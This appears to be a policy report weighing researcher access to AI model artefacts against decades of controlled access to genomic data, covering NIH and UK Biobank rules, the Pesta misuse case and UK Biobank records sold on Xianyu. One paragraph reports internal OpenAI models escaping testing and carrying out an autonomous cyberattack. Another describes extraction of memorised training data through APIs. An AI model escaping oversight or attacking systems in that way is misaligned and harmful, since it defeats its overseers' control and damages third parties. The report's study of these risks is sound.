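Defences against distillation could also harm safety research. The agencies advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Anthropic says it looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow ability, but many evaluations also use prompts like these. If a company mistook a researcher for a distiller, the researcher could unknowingly publish results about a deliberately degraded model. Registering researchers' accounts would reduce this risk.

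### Other people's data and dangerous transcripts

Training sets can contain private information and copyrighted work. A researcher with a copy of the dataset could expose all of it, and one with only a search tool could still find a stranger's address. The model can memorise passages, so it is also a source of this material, though a weaker one. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) defines extraction as prompting a model and getting text that matches, exactly or approximately, something in a set of protected content. Extraction requires only an API, typically one that returns probabilities for at most 20 possible tokens at each step.

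Fine-tuned models can leak the private examples used to adapt them. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) proposes hindering this by altering the logits the model returns, but says an attacker could still estimate the true probabilities with many more queries. Releasing the weights makes such leaks permanent because the developer can no longer filter the model's output.

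Sharing data can cause harm, mainly to the people it describes and the authors whose work it includes. The company may face complaints or lawsuits, which gives it a reason for secrecy that has little to do with safety. An author who wants to know whether a company used her book needs some of the access it would rather refuse.

The more a model managed to do in a test, the more dangerous the transcript is to share. A transcript of a failed attempt to plan a biological attack may be harmless, but a transcript of a successful one may contain the plan. Records of safeguard tests carry a similar risk, because a record of how someone got past a filter also shows others how to do it. Charnock and colleagues warn that fine-tuning and access to safety filters would give evaluators this kind of information, which could help adversaries if it leaked. They add that a malicious evaluator could use a version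 of the model that doesn't refuse requests to prepare a cyberattack.

A company cannot take back a working recipe for a pathogen once it leaks, though it can repair a filter on its own servers. Even transcripts of harmless tasks have commercial value, because long records of a model using tools are good for training other models through distillation. Leaked test questions can also contaminate later tests.

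### What does sharing add?

Much of this material resembles things that anyone can already download. The marginal-risk argument holds that only the difference should count. For material shared with a vetted researcher, a rough version is:

added risk = chance of escape or misuse × (harm possible with the material − harm possible without it)

The last term covers what people can do with open-weight models, including those stripped of safeguards, and with ordinary sources such as textbooks. If a closed model is no more capable than the best open one, a thief gains little from stealing it. This is a reason to give generous access to older models, many of which are still useful for research. Letting one evaluator read a few thousand chains of thought under contract also adds very little commercial risk, because rivals already obtain millions of responses through false accounts.

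The argument is weaker for the most advanced closed models, which can do things that open ones cannot. Even the three-month lag that Raschka estimates could matter, because software makers may need that long to repair flaws that a new model can find. An unreleased model may be further ahead. His figure is also an average over benchmarks, and two models with similar general ability can differ widely in a dangerous one, particularly because some developers filter hazardous biology out of their training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that such filtering has significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies, though it failed in another.

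Small increases in potential harm can also add up. Each release raises the level of harm that is already possible, which makes the next release look safer by comparison. A long series of releases that each add a negligible amount could together make possible a level of harm that no company would have accepted from a single release.

The harm that sharing adds is poorly measured. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that no one can centrally monitor open-weight models, which makes their real effects hard to study. Kembery and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test how each form of access changes a model's performance on harmful tasks and its resistance to attack. The results would at least replace general arguments about openness with figures for particular artefacts.

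### Open release, controlled access and secrecy

Open release gives a model to a much larger audience than safety research requires, and nobody can reverse a release that turns out badly. There is still a good case for openly releasing models well behind the frontier. The maker of an openly released model cannot cut researchers off after an embarrassing result, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier. Openness also spreads economic power. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

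Supporters of controlled access want to keep the research benefits while sharing with fewer people. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage the risks with technical and legal safeguards that other industries already use, and that the benefits might then outweigh the risks. The obvious objection is the LLaMA leak, which is a strong argument against sending out files but a much weaker one against letting researchers query a model that stays on the company's servers. Controlled access also has a political drawback, because whoever grants permission can favour friendly researchers.

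Some companies treat secrecy as a safety measure. Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4. Google held back its PaLM model partly for security reasons, according to The Decoder. Secrecy can help, because attackers benefit from knowing how a system works, and a company should not publish a flaw in its filters before fixing it. Secrecy is weaker as a general policy, because outsiders have recovered models' hidden widths and hidden reasoning anyway, and it keeps out the people most likely to report a problem.

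Keeping a model private doesn't make it harmless either. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack that Hugging Face detected on its systems in July 2026. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping internal testing.

### Have vetted researchers leaked anything?

The evidence is thin. LLaMA is the clearest case, but neither CyberScoop nor the senators identified who first passed on the files. It could have been an approved researcher, a colleague with access to the same computer, or someone who had deceived Meta. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by third parties unlikely but give no rate. The lack of other well-known cases is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders have had deep access to a closed model, and a company might not announce a leak.

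Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most commonly exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. This is a reason to verify who applicants are, but it is weak evidence of how genuine researchers behave once admitted. In one small example of good behaviour, Carlini's team reports deleting a competitor's data despite having strong commercial reasons to keep it. The long record of controlled access to genetic data is a better guide to how often approved users break the rules.

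### Ranking the artefacts

The ranking below assumes a model more capable than any open-weight one. For an older model, the danger to the public is lower in almost every row, but people named in the training data are just as exposed. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured most of these harms.

| Artefact, most severe first | Danger to the public | Loss to the company or others | Reversibility |
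|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and late checkpoints | Very high: the holder can remove safeguards | Very high: a rival gets a working product | None |
| Transcripts of successful dangerous tests | High if they contain a usable method | Moderate | Low: the company can repair its filters but not erase a method |
| Use of a version with few safeguards | High while access lasts | Moderate | Fairly high: the company can end access, but outputs remain |
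| Raw chain of thought | Moderate: it can spread dangerous abilities | High | Moderate: the company can stop supplying it, but saved text remains |
| Training data | Usually low | High, including for people and authors in the data | None for copies; moderate for a search tool |
| Source code and training methods | Low to moderate: they help others build similar models | High | None |
| Activations and gradients | Low to moderate: gradients help attackers | Moderate | Fairly high: the company can close the interface |
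| Logits | Low | Low to moderate | Fairly high: companies have changed their APIs before |
| Scores | Very low | Low, apart from embarrassment | None, but little needs reversing |

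## How do genomics repositories decide who sees what?

Geneticists began writing common rules for sharing data in the 1990s and revised them whenever a new kind of data or a new form of abuse made the old ones inadequate. As with model weights, nobody can recall a genome once it has been copied. Many of the rules come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds medical research and runs several of the main repositories.

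### Publishing within a day

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was a publicly funded effort by laboratories in six countries to read a complete human genome. In February 1996, its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should put new human DNA sequences longer than about 1,000 letters into public databases every day, free for anyone to use. The project's US funders had previously allowed laboratories six months to release their data, and most biologists released data only when they published a paper.

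*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the Bermuda Principles' rule of daily release to biologists who studied a nematode worm and had found that sharing unfinished work helped them coordinate and catch errors. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, argued for doing the same with the human genome. Daily release also addressed a fear that gene patents would hold up research. The principles succeeded partly because NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so countries that wanted to stay in the project had to go along. Germany, Japan and France made exceptions to their own data policies to do so.

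Laboratories that released their data daily risked having a rival publish the first analysis of it. About 40 people, including data producers, data users and journal editors, met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003 to discuss this problem. They divided responsibility among three groups, according to Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003). Funders should make free release a condition of their grants and support producers in analysing their own data. Producers should release data immediately and publish a description of the analyses they plan. Users should cite the producers and respect those plans.

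The agreement had no penalties. Anyone could still use the data for any purpose, and the attendees accepted that some users would behave badly. They reasoned that any restriction strong enough to guarantee that data producers could publish first would defeat the purpose of early release.

A workshop in Toronto in May 2009 extended early release to more kinds of large datasets and confirmed that data producers may publish the first overall analysis. It encouraged them to announce their intentions in a citable "marker paper". The pig genome consortium set out its planned analyses in one such paper, *Pig genome sequence*. Some repositories have since made these guidelines contractual. For example, the access agreement of UMIC, a medical data centre in Uganda, requires recipients to follow both the Fort Lauderdale guidelines and the Toronto Statement.

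### A gate for individual records

Genome-wide association studies raised a privacy problem that the Bermuda Principles did not address. These studies compare the DNA of thousands of people, with and without a disease, at hundreds of thousands of positions where people commonly differ. The Human Genome Project had used a few anonymous donors, but the data from these studies linked each participant's DNA to facts about their health. Removing names only partly protected participants, because a person's DNA also identifies them.

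A 2007 NIH policy split the data into two tiers. Anyone could read study descriptions and summary results, but access to individual participants' records was restricted through a repository called dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. A 2014 policy extended the rules to more types of data, as The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* reported.

A heart specialist who wants to know whether a gene variant raises the risk of stroke can start with dbGaP's public study pages, which describe each study's design and files. The *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026), from NCBI, the NIH centre that runs the repository, suggests using these pages to judge whether the individual records would be useful before requesting them.

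The applicant must hold a senior post, roughly that of a professor with her own laboratory, and she applies together with her university. The application lists the datasets, the colleagues who will use them and the person responsible for computer security. It also includes a research use statement, a short account of what she wants to find out and how. A signing official submits the application for the university, which makes the university answerable for her conduct. Collaborators at other institutions need separate approval.

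The request then goes to a data access committee of NIH staff. When the original investigators deposited their data, their institution certified which uses the participants' consent forms allowed. The committee compares the research use statement with those limits. If participants agreed only to research on heart disease and stroke, the specialist's project passes, but a study of intelligence would not. The committee does not judge whether the project is good science, and it cannot refuse a request because the findings might embarrass the original investigators. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data sharing*, note that such committees are usually independent, so the decision isn't left to individual researchers.

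The specialist and her university also accept an agreement called a Data Use Certification. It forbids her from trying to identify participants or giving the data to anyone outside the approved request. According to *A FAIR guide for data providers to maximise sharing*, a set of recommendations on handling human genomic data, her contract is with the US government. She can now download the encrypted files.

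Approval lasts a year. To renew it, the researcher reports her progress, publications and any breach of the rules. When the project ends, she files a close-out report and destroys her copies, along with most of the data she derived from them. NIH therefore has firm control over whether she gets access, but once the files are on the university's computers, it relies largely on her and the university to report what happens to them.

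### Finding one person in a crowd

The public tier originally included summary statistics, such as the share of participants who carried each gene variant. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger et al., 2008) showed that someone could find an individual in these averages, which geneticists had assumed was impossible. The finding came from forensic work on how to tell whether one person's DNA is present in a sample that contains many people's.

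At each position they considered, DNA comes in two common versions, A and B, and everyone has two copies. Let *Y* be the share of a person's copies that are A, which must be 0, 0.5 or 1. Let *M* be the share of A in the mixture, and *P* the share in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each position, the method calculates:

*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

*D* is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. For example, suppose that A makes up 40% of copies in the reference population and 41% in the mixture. For someone with two copies of A, *D* is |1 − 0.40| − |1 − 0.41|, or 0.01. This means almost nothing by itself, because chance could easily produce such a small difference. But a person whose DNA is in the mixture pulls it very slightly towards their own genotype at every position, and the test adds up these pulls:

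*T* = (average of *D*) × √*s* / (standard deviation of *D*)

Here *s* is the number of positions. For someone outside the mixture, *T* should be near zero. For someone inside it, *T* grows with the square root of *s*, so a hundred times as many positions makes *T* about ten times as large.

Homer and colleagues mixed DNA from known people and measured it at roughly 500,000 positions. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every tested person who was present and flagged no one who was absent, even when each person contributed well under 1% of the DNA. They could distinguish who was present from who was absent just as well with only 50,000 positions. Their simulations suggested that the method would still work on a mixture of 1,000 people. In some two-person mixtures, the test also flagged contributors' close relatives, so a parent's DNA could be used to detect that a son or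 daughter had contributed.

The same arithmetic works on a study's published averages, which describe a mixture of its participants. Carlini and colleagues' attack on language models similarly combined many outputs that each revealed very little.

The attack requires the target's genotype and a reference population of matching ancestry, so it can't identify a stranger from a table of averages alone. It reveals only whether the target took part in the study, but that can still be sensitive. If the averages describe patients with schizophrenia, for example, taking part implies a diagnosis.

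NIH put its summary statistics under controlled access in August 2008. In 2018 it made most of them public again, but kept controls on studies that the submitting institution had marked as sensitive. This partial reversal was sensible, because someone who already holds a person's genotype can learn a good deal from it without any study, while for ten years scientists had to apply to dbGaP for a table of averages. Joly, Dove and colleagues (2012) had argued in *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World*, a paper about the access office of an international cancer project, that restrictions on open access should be exceptional. Homer and colleagues had also wanted better ways to share individual records confidentially, rather than less sharing, because averages could not fully conceal individuals.

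### Labels for data and passports for people

A researcher who needs data from several countries may have to satisfy a different committee for each dataset. The FAIR guide describes the paperwork as a huge burden, because institutions do not coordinate their standards. The committees nevertheless have procedures and problems in common, according to a survey of members around the world in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024).

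The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, has developed two tools that could remove some of the repetition. The first, the Data Use Ontology, is a vocabulary of machine-readable codes for what participants agreed to. A dataset can carry several codes.

| Code | What it means | A request that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | Any research is allowed | Use for a purpose other than research |
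| HMB | Research must concern health or medicine | A study of prehistoric migration |
| DS | Research must concern a named disease | A diabetes study that wants data reserved for stroke |
| NPU | Only not-for-profit users are allowed | A drug company's project |
| IRB | The project needs approval from an ethics board | An application without that approval |

A program can compare these codes with the answers on an application form and suggest a decision immediately. But it cannot verify that the applicant has described the project honestly, and it handles borderline cases poorly, such as whether a study of blood pressure counts as research on stroke. Codes therefore save a committee the most time on simple requests.

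The second tool, the GA4GH Passport, is a digital record that describes the researcher. It contains "visas", which are statements signed by organisations with relevant knowledge. For instance, a university can confirm that a researcher works there, and a data access committee can confirm that it has approved her for a particular dataset. Another repository can check the signature without investigating the same facts again.

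Passports are useful for registered access, an arrangement between open release and case-by-case approval. In *Toward better governance of human genomic data* (2021), O'Doherty, Shabani and colleagues explain that registered access lets people who have passed a check get data more quickly. But the check reveals little about what a person will do with a particular dataset.

### Stricter security since 2025

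Recent US rules address risks from foreign governments as well as careless researchers. Updated security practices for users of NIH's controlled genomic data took effect on 25 January 2025, according to Harvard Medical School's *NIH Implementation Update*. They rely on NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information on computers outside the government. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in "countries of concern", which include China and Russia, from its controlled repositories.

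In September 2025, NIH set common standards for repositories it supports where federal employees review access requests (NIH, 2025). Rules on standard access procedures took effect in November, and rules on security and transparency followed in February 2026. NIH's *2026 Extramural Community Days* (2026), two online briefings for institutions, also covered identity proofing, or verifying that applicants are who they claim to be. In Britain, guidance from the Department of Health and Social Care, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), sets expectations for how approved users get access.

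Some scientists think the security standard is excessive. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, objects that researchers with fewer resources cannot readily meet it, which effectively prevents sharing. Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, adds that its designers had national security information in mind, whereas most of NIH's controlled datasets no longer carry participants' names. Their objection is serious because a rule that only rich universities can follow reduces the number of people able to check a result. But removing names does not make DNA anonymous, so ordinary office security may still not be enough.

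### When a model counts as a copy of the data

Models can memorise training data, so a researcher who shares a generative model trained on people's DNA might also be sharing the DNA. NIH addressed this risk in March 2025 in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, which classifies generative models developed with controlled data, and their weights, as "data derivatives". The agreement that covers the original files therefore also covers the model.

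Researchers may still train such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. Pasting controlled data into a public AI tool also breaks the agreement. These restrictions apply until NIH issues fuller guidance.

NIH's rule applies whether or not a particular model has memorised anyone's DNA. This is defensible as a temporary measure, because it is hard to prove that a model has memorised nothing. But it makes published results harder to check, because outsiders who doubt a result based on such a model must get approval themselves before they can examine the model.

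NIH already allows a less restrictive arrangement for a different tool, the imputation server. Genetic tests usually measure only some positions in a person's DNA, and imputation estimates the rest from patterns in a large reference panel. At one NIH-backed server, researchers upload their genotypes and get encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days. They benefit from the panel's controlled data without receiving a copy. NIH does not yet let users build their own servers, but it has asked whether it should. It suggested conditions for doing so, including that the servers be protected against attacks designed for imputation servers and be funded or run by a federal agency.

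### The draft policy of December 2025

NIH (2025) raised the question about imputation servers in a notice published on 18 December 2025, which proposed one policy for deciding which human data need controlled access. The proposal lists 11 types, including genomic data, personal health data, precise location and images of the face or head. Researchers could release these openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it.

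Repositories outside NIH's own list would have to review each request in advance, authenticate applicants, restrict sharing with countries of concern and use adequate computer security. NIH would not accept user registration alone as controlled access, so a registered-access repository that checks people once and does not examine their later requests might not qualify.

The proposal would also change the 2014 genomic policy so that its requirements for consent and sharing apply to any study with human genomic data from at least 100 people. Researchers would have six months to make the data available through an approved repository, compared with one day under the Bermuda Principles, and would not have to share the raw output of their sequencing machines. Summary results might face fewer restrictions, since NIH cites them as an example of data that typically should not need controls.

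NIH received 142 comments on the draft policy before the deadline of 18 March 2026. One respondent, FASEB, a federation of biological societies, asked NIH to clarify what institutions must do to manage controlled data (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Responds to Proposed NIH Controlled-Access Data Policy*). NIH has not adopted the draft. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, describes it as still under consideration.

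### Six projects and five functions

Other projects have made very different choices about who controls access. O'Doherty and colleagues compared six of them, which they selected for variety rather than as models of good practice.

| Project | Who can get individual-level data? | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Genome Project | Anyone | Identifiable data are public, and participants cannot restrict their use |
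| All of Us (US) | Registered researchers whom a committee has approved | They may study any topic that meets the criteria for allowable use |
| H3Africa | Researchers who apply through a central process | Its own researchers get 23 months of exclusive access |
| 100,000 Genomes Project (England) | Researchers whom an Access Review Committee has approved | A panel represents the participants |
| Taiwan Biobank | Genuine researchers who apply | A law on biobanks governs access |
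| PEER (US) | Researchers whom individual participants accept | Each participant decides what to share, and with whom |

O'Doherty and colleagues judge such arrangements by five functions of good governance: making data available, complying with the law, preventing harmful uses, treating researchers and communities fairly, and serving the public. These functions can conflict. The Personal Genome Project makes data as available as possible but cannot stop a use that participants would find offensive. PEER lets participants stop such uses, but it has to ask each of them.

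H3Africa's period of exclusive access would have been unacceptable under the Bermuda Principles. It exists because African researchers often have less money and computing equipment than their competitors elsewhere, who could otherwise analyse African data first. Delaying release can therefore be fair when the people who produced the data lack the resources to compete. But a delay of nearly two years is a loss to everyone else, and it is justified only if researchers in Africa benefit from it.

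O'Doherty and colleagues accept that projects may reasonably balance the five functions in different ways, but they say every project should be transparent about how it made its choices, who took part and what powers its committees have. Most of the six did not specify the criteria their central bodies used to decide which uses were acceptable. Without those criteria, a refused applicant has little basis for arguing that the decision was wrong. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, which applied the same functions to newer NIH-supported platforms, found that some described their policies much more openly than others.

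Participants may have a voice but not much power. An earlier draft of *Better governance of human genomic data*, by O'Doherty and colleagues, raised the possible criticism that the English project's ethics advisers lacked the "teeth" to enforce ethical norms on the committee that grants access. The published version says more mildly that the capacity of such advisers to monitor and enforce is uncertain. It leaves open who should make repositories and researchers follow their rules.

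## Where did controlled access to genetic data succeed, and how was it abused?

Controlled access has let tens of thousands of scientists study genetic data too sensitive to publish, and the known violations are few by comparison. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that NIH has approved more than 92,000 access requests since 2007. Government records from the same period show at least 63 incidents in which someone released data improperly, used it for an unapproved purpose or left it open to theft.

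That is about one known incident for every 1,460 approvals. The figure is only a rough guide, because one researcher may hold many approvals and one incident may expose thousands of people. It also leaves out violations NIH never heard about.

UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers, has also given many researchers access. Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, count more than 22,000 users in 60 countries and over 18,000 peer-reviewed papers, but call the charity's reputation tarnished. When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it gave them specific datasets to answer a question stated in advance. From about 2017 it also let them explore broader datasets without a fixed hypothesis, according to UK Biobank (2026), a report by an oversight committee of its board. Applications from abroad then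 rose substantially. The change probably made the data much more useful, but it also made it harder to tell when a researcher had strayed from the approved purpose.

These totals show that a repository can vet very large numbers of outsiders. They are weak evidence that the vetting was efficient, because they don't include how many applicants the repository refused, how long the others waited or how many gave up.

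### Real credentials and a false purpose

The best-documented abuse of controlled access at NIH began in April 2018, when Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for data from a study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. He said he was researching sex differences in brain size and cognitive ability. A month earlier John Fuerst, a graduate student who worked with him, had written that a focus on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race and intelligence. The group expected NIH to refuse a request that stated this aim.

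NIH approved the application. According to McIntire, Pesta and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. Pesta also uploaded children's genetic data to an outside service that predicts skin, hair and eye colour. He did this without NIH's approval and acknowledged it as an "oversight", according to the Sixth Circuit appeals court's ruling in his later lawsuit, *Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ. et al*.

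In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper claiming that, among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably because of their genes. Geneticists objected that the paper gave too little weight to other explanations. Its data came from children, and its only measure of their social circumstances was their parents' education, so it could not account for differences in income, for example.

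NIH ordered Pesta to stop work the next month and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, NIH approved his request for data from a second project, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which had collected brain scans, test results and DNA from more than 11,000 children. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why it had approved the request. In 2021 it suspended Pesta from its repositories for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever issued, and Cleveland State fired him in 2022.

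Pesta sued, arguing that the university had punished him for his views. In November 2025 the appeal court ruled that he lacked evidence that the university's stated reasons were a pretext, according to Bloomberg Law's *Professor Loses Appeal Over Firing for Racial IQ Gap Article* (2025). In his petition to the Supreme Court, Pesta (2026) calls the rules he allegedly broke obscure and says the university was equally at fault.

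Pesta's case involved both unpopular conclusions and broken rules. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a court opinion describing a scientist's complaint that Pesta had violated the data agreement and that a statement in the paper conflicted with an NIH policy against stigmatising groups. The case against Pesta was strong enough without the charge of stigmatising groups. An agency can prove that a researcher violated a data agreement from emails and computer records, without deciding whether the paper is right. Applying a policy against stigma requires a judgement about the findings, and a gatekeeper with something to hide could easily abuse the power to make such judgements.

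The ban did not stop the research. McIntire found at least 16 papers by the group based on the children's data. Some co-authors were ineligible for access, including a professor at a Russian state university. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed the Philadelphia data as NIH instructed, but couldn't say for certain whether Fuerst had made a copy. NIH could suspend Pesta because he had signed its agreement and needed its permission for further data. It had much less power over collaborators who had signed nothing and already had the data they wanted.

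Another person got the ABCD data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university. McIntire reports that this researcher, whom NIH has not publicly identified, was in China, and that the data's rules prohibited sharing it there. Better identity checks could have stopped this deception, but they would not have stopped Pesta, who really was a university professor.

NIH has since introduced a portal for the ABCD data that requires users to complete training and pass a test on responsible use. This may prevent accidental violations, but Pesta's group had discussed how to get around the rules, so a test would probably have taught them little.

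### Careless copies and borrowed accounts

UK Biobank's older problem was careless handling of data. For 12 years, the biobank let researchers download participants' records, without names, if they agreed to keep the records secure and delete them at the end of a three-year project. More than 4,000 projects received data this way. Journals commonly require authors to publish their analysis code, and some researchers posted participants' records along with their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

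The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking it to remove data. It also cites a Guardian investigation that found such data had appeared online dozens of times. Taking a file down does not delete the copies people have already made.

In October 2024, after the Guardian published claims about misuse of its data, UK Biobank sought to reassure participants about its controls. *A message to our participants* (2024) described in-depth vetting, legally binding agreements and annual reports that staff compared with the original applications. It also said researchers would no longer download data and would instead analyse it on a secure online platform. But when the rule changed that year, about 3,000 existing projects were allowed to keep data they had already downloaded, and the new platform also had a security flaw.

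UK Biobank had marked its own files on the platform as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download files they had created so that they could publish their results. Someone could alter a table of participants' records, save it as a new file and export it as if it were a research result. The rules forbade this, but nothing on the platform checked the file's contents.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one described data on all 500,000 people.

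Staff could trace records to a particular approved project using the identifiers in a seller's screenshot. At two hospitals, Second Xiangya and Tongji, the lead researchers said that someone not registered for the project had used a registered colleague's account. One of these unregistered users was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. The third listing remains unexplained. Its screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but a dataset the hospital had obtained from the seller matched a different project in Shanghai.

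UK Biobank believes that nobody bought participants' records through the listings, although a firm working for it obtained an extract from one seller. The oversight committee admits that it relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts and had little opportunity to verify them. The records contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that participant's help. This is only partly reassuring, because a buyer who identified someone would have little reason to report it.

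### Who may publish first?

Some disputes are about credit. *Codifying Collegiality*, a survey of data sharing in the life sciences, describes an early dbGaP rule that gave the scientists who deposited a genetic study 12 months in which only they and their collaborators could publish on it. Other researchers could see the data during that time.

GISAID, a database of virus sequences that became central to research on COVID-19, relies on similar restraint. Its users agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and to try to collaborate with them. In March 2023 an international group of scientists published a report on which animals had been at the Huanan market in Wuhan, based on sequences that Chinese researchers had uploaded from samples taken there. GISAID suspended the scientists' access, saying they had broken its terms by publishing while the Chinese team's paper was under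 review. The scientists denied breaking the terms and said they had offered to collaborate, and GISAID soon restored their access.

GISAID had reason to protect the laboratories that supply its data, since they might stop sharing if others could publish first. But the sequences were relevant to how the pandemic began, so a long embargo was hard to justify. GISAID also interpreted its own rule, decided that the scientists had broken it and imposed the penalty. Even a few days' suspension can matter when no one else holds the data, and other users may hesitate to publish something GISAID won't like.

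### How the violations came to light

| Case | What revealed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia data used to study race and intelligence | A published paper and complaints from scientists | NIH suspended Pesta for three years; his university fired him |
| ABCD data used by ineligible researchers | Published papers, then a newspaper investigation | The group kept publishing |
| False American affiliation, 2024 | The first clue is not public | NIH changed its checks |
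| UK Biobank records on GitHub | Searches online, including a newspaper's | UK Biobank sent takedown notices |
| UK Biobank records for sale on Xianyu | An anonymous email | UK Biobank banned four hospitals and closed its platform |

Outsiders detected much of the abuse. UK Biobank already employed a firm to watch the internet for its data, but that monitoring had missed every Xianyu listing. An independent risk expert who advised the oversight committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without an anonymous researcher's email. Eleven days after that email, a second anonymous researcher reported a Chinese training company that may have been using participants' records. Staff could not conclusively link the second researcher's sample to any project.

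The platform's operator looks for suspicious activity, such as unusual downloads, only after it has happened. By June 2026 UK Biobank had received the operator's logs going back to mid-2024 and begun to review them, but warned that the logs might be incomplete.

The known cases are a lower bound, and probably unrepresentative, because private misuse is much harder to detect than a stolen dataset on a public marketplace or a paper that names its source. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish blogger in Pesta's group, suggested getting data for analyses the group would never publish, so that they could test their beliefs in private. According to McIntire, the US Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported in April 2025 that NIH lacked the resources to monitor all downloads properly and might be missing violations that researchers didn't report.

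An AI company would face the same problem if an outsider copied a model's outputs and told no one. A low number of complaints about approved users would be weak evidence that they were all behaving well, unless the company also had some way to check for misuse.

### Contracts that nobody inspects

UK Biobank's agreements already allowed it to audit the institutions that received its data. Yet by June 2026 about 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted their copies after their agreements ended. Some of them may have deleted the files and ignored the reminders. UK Biobank can't tell which, and even a signed confirmation wouldn't prove that the files had been deleted.

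UK Biobank's annual reporting has a similar weakness. Institutions attest each year that they are following the agreement, and UK Biobank compares their publications with the approved project and checks whether the authors were registered. These checks could catch a researcher who publishes on the wrong subject, but not the postgraduate at Second Xiangya, who wasn't on the project and was selling the data rather than publishing it.

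Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the Xianyu case to argue that oversight should continue after a repository grants access, in proportion to the risk. Inoue would keep the initial review and combine technical measures, such as activity logs, with clear institutional responsibility for what happens to the data. This seems right. The hospitals in these cases were real, their projects had approval, and the people who took the data had never applied, so the initial review was not obviously careless.

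The oversight committee now wants UK Biobank to audit deletions, starting where the risk is greatest. Outside audits might be expensive, but auditing even a small sample would give the other institutions a reason to take the annual form seriously.

### Punishing the institution

Both NIH and UK Biobank make the researcher's institution a party to the agreement, so they can punish the institution when they cannot punish the individual. UK Biobank had no agreement with the two people who borrowed accounts, but it banned the four hospitals and began closing their other projects. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate inquiry into whether a third party had committed a crime.

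A ban on a hospital also ends the work of colleagues who did nothing wrong. That unfairness helps the ban work, because it gives everyone at the hospital a reason to object when someone shares a password. But UK Biobank may have been harsher than necessary to Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, China-Japan Union Hospital. It banned both before it had an explanation for the third listing, and says it may reconsider when the investigation ends. A short suspension would have protected the data equally well in the meantime.

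Institutions can also impose penalties that a repository cannot. NIH could bar Pesta from its data for three years, but only his university could dismiss him. Such penalties work when the institution cares about its reputation and can take away something the researcher wants to keep. They are of little use against freelance researchers, who may have no employer to complain to. An AI company that wants to admit independent testers would have the same problem.

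### Shutting out the honest as well

Gatekeepers have responded to abuse partly by making access harder for everyone, as NIH did with the security standard in force since January 2025. AMIA (2026), an association of specialists in medical information, asked NIH to avoid prescriptive standards that burden institutions with few resources. Susan Tapert also objected to the standard in the comments that NIH collected. She helps lead the ABCD Study, so she has direct experience of both the misuse and the rules meant to prevent it. She notes that thousands of approved investigators use her studies each year.

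The ABCD cases partly support her. A stricter computer standard might have ruled out the machine in Pesta's home, but it would not have exposed his misleading application or the false affiliation in 2024, however much a university spent on meeting it.

Excluding whole countries is a blunter response. NIH's 2025 ban on institutions in China and other "countries of concern" would have kept out the four hospitals in the Xianyu case, had they applied to NIH, along with every honest scientist at them. The ban is easier to defend as protection against foreign governments than as a way to find trustworthy researchers. Shared passwords and unchecked exports also happen outside China, and someone willing to invent an American affiliation may get in anyway.

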